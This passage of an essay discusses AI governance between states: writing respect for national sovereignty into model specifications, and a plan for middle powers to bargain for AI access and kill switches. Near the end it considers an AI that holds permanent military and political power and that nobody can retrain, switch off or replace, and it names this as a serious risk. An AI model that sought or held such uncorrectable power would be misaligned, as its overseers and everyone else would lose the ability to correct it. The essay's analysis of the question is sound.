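Humans could use that influence to make non-intervention part of how AI systems behave. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest this for relations between states. They worry that a foreign government might attack the United States to stop it from developing AI that could threaten that government's survival. To reassure such governments, the United States could have developers write respect for national sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave and that developers train it to follow. A model trained this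 way might refuse to plan the overthrow of a foreign government even if an American official asked it to.

Patell and Guest do not think a written rule would be enough. A government that planned to dominate others would also want to look harmless until it was strong enough. If it expected to gain 100 from domination, it would spend 10 on a reassuring gesture. Money placed in escrow, which the government would forfeit if it broke its promise, could deter it, but only if the sum was larger than the expected gain. Intentions might also change with a new president, or with the experience of so much power.

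An absolute guarantee would be harder still. Users have often got models to do things the developers had forbidden. Foreign inspectors would have to check that the known models followed the rule and that no secret ones existed. Each model would also have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the rule. Patell and Guest warn that a technique able to make one principle permanent could also be used to make a bad one permanent.

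Developers could write a similar rule to protect human self-government from AI systems themselves. It would raise the same problem of trust and the old problem of wording. Suppose a finance ministry asked a model to draft a loan agreement that required the borrower to cut food subsidies. Under a rule against coercing other states, it would be unclear whether the model should refuse.

Model specifications do have one advantage over UN resolutions, because training can change what an AI system tends to do, though not yet reliably. The United States could vote for resolution 2131 and go on planning coups because the text did not change what its officials wanted.

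### Bargaining before the advantage is gone

In its newsletter, the research organisation Forethought sets out a plan for middle powers such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The plan assumes that American companies will probably develop superintelligence first, and that other countries could then become economically and militarily irrelevant. But the United States currently needs its allies' chips, chip-making equipment and diplomatic support to stay ahead of China.

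Forethought wants these countries to use that need to secure lasting access to the best AI. They could build data centres at home, invest in AI companies and adopt AI so widely that cutting them off would be expensive. If the United States refused them access, they should be willing to supply China instead. Later, they might even demand kill switches in American data centres, so they could disable the computers if the United States broke the agreement.

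They would also ask for superintelligence that refuses to help the United States or China crush them. The United States could still grow much richer than everyone else, so it would give up only the option of conquest or interference. Weak states asked for something close to this in 1965. On Forethought's optimistic view, giving up that option would be a small sacrifice, because seizing control of other countries is not an important American goal.

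Forethought also sees a serious problem with the plan. The United States could bind itself completely only if it could not retrain the AI, switch it off or replace it with an obedient one. To reassure its allies, it would be giving an AI permanent military and political power, which Forethought admits might be deeply unpopular. If that AI turned out to have harmful goals of its own, neither the Americans nor the allies could correct it, so a plan meant to protect weak states could leave all humans weaker.

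Only a few countries could carry out the plan. The Netherlands makes machines that advanced chip factories need, and Taiwan makes the chips, so their position is more like that of the oil producers in 1973 than that of most NAM members. Chad, which has nothing comparable to withhold, would benefit from a rule that protected every state, but the countries with leverage might settle for access for themselves.

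They might not stay together either. The United States could offer Japan better terms than South Korea, or guarantee a supply of computing power to the first country that signs. Forethought argues that countries should begin bargaining now, because their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead. But starting early also gives the United States more time to make separate deals, and a government that expects its leverage to disappear has good reason to accept one.
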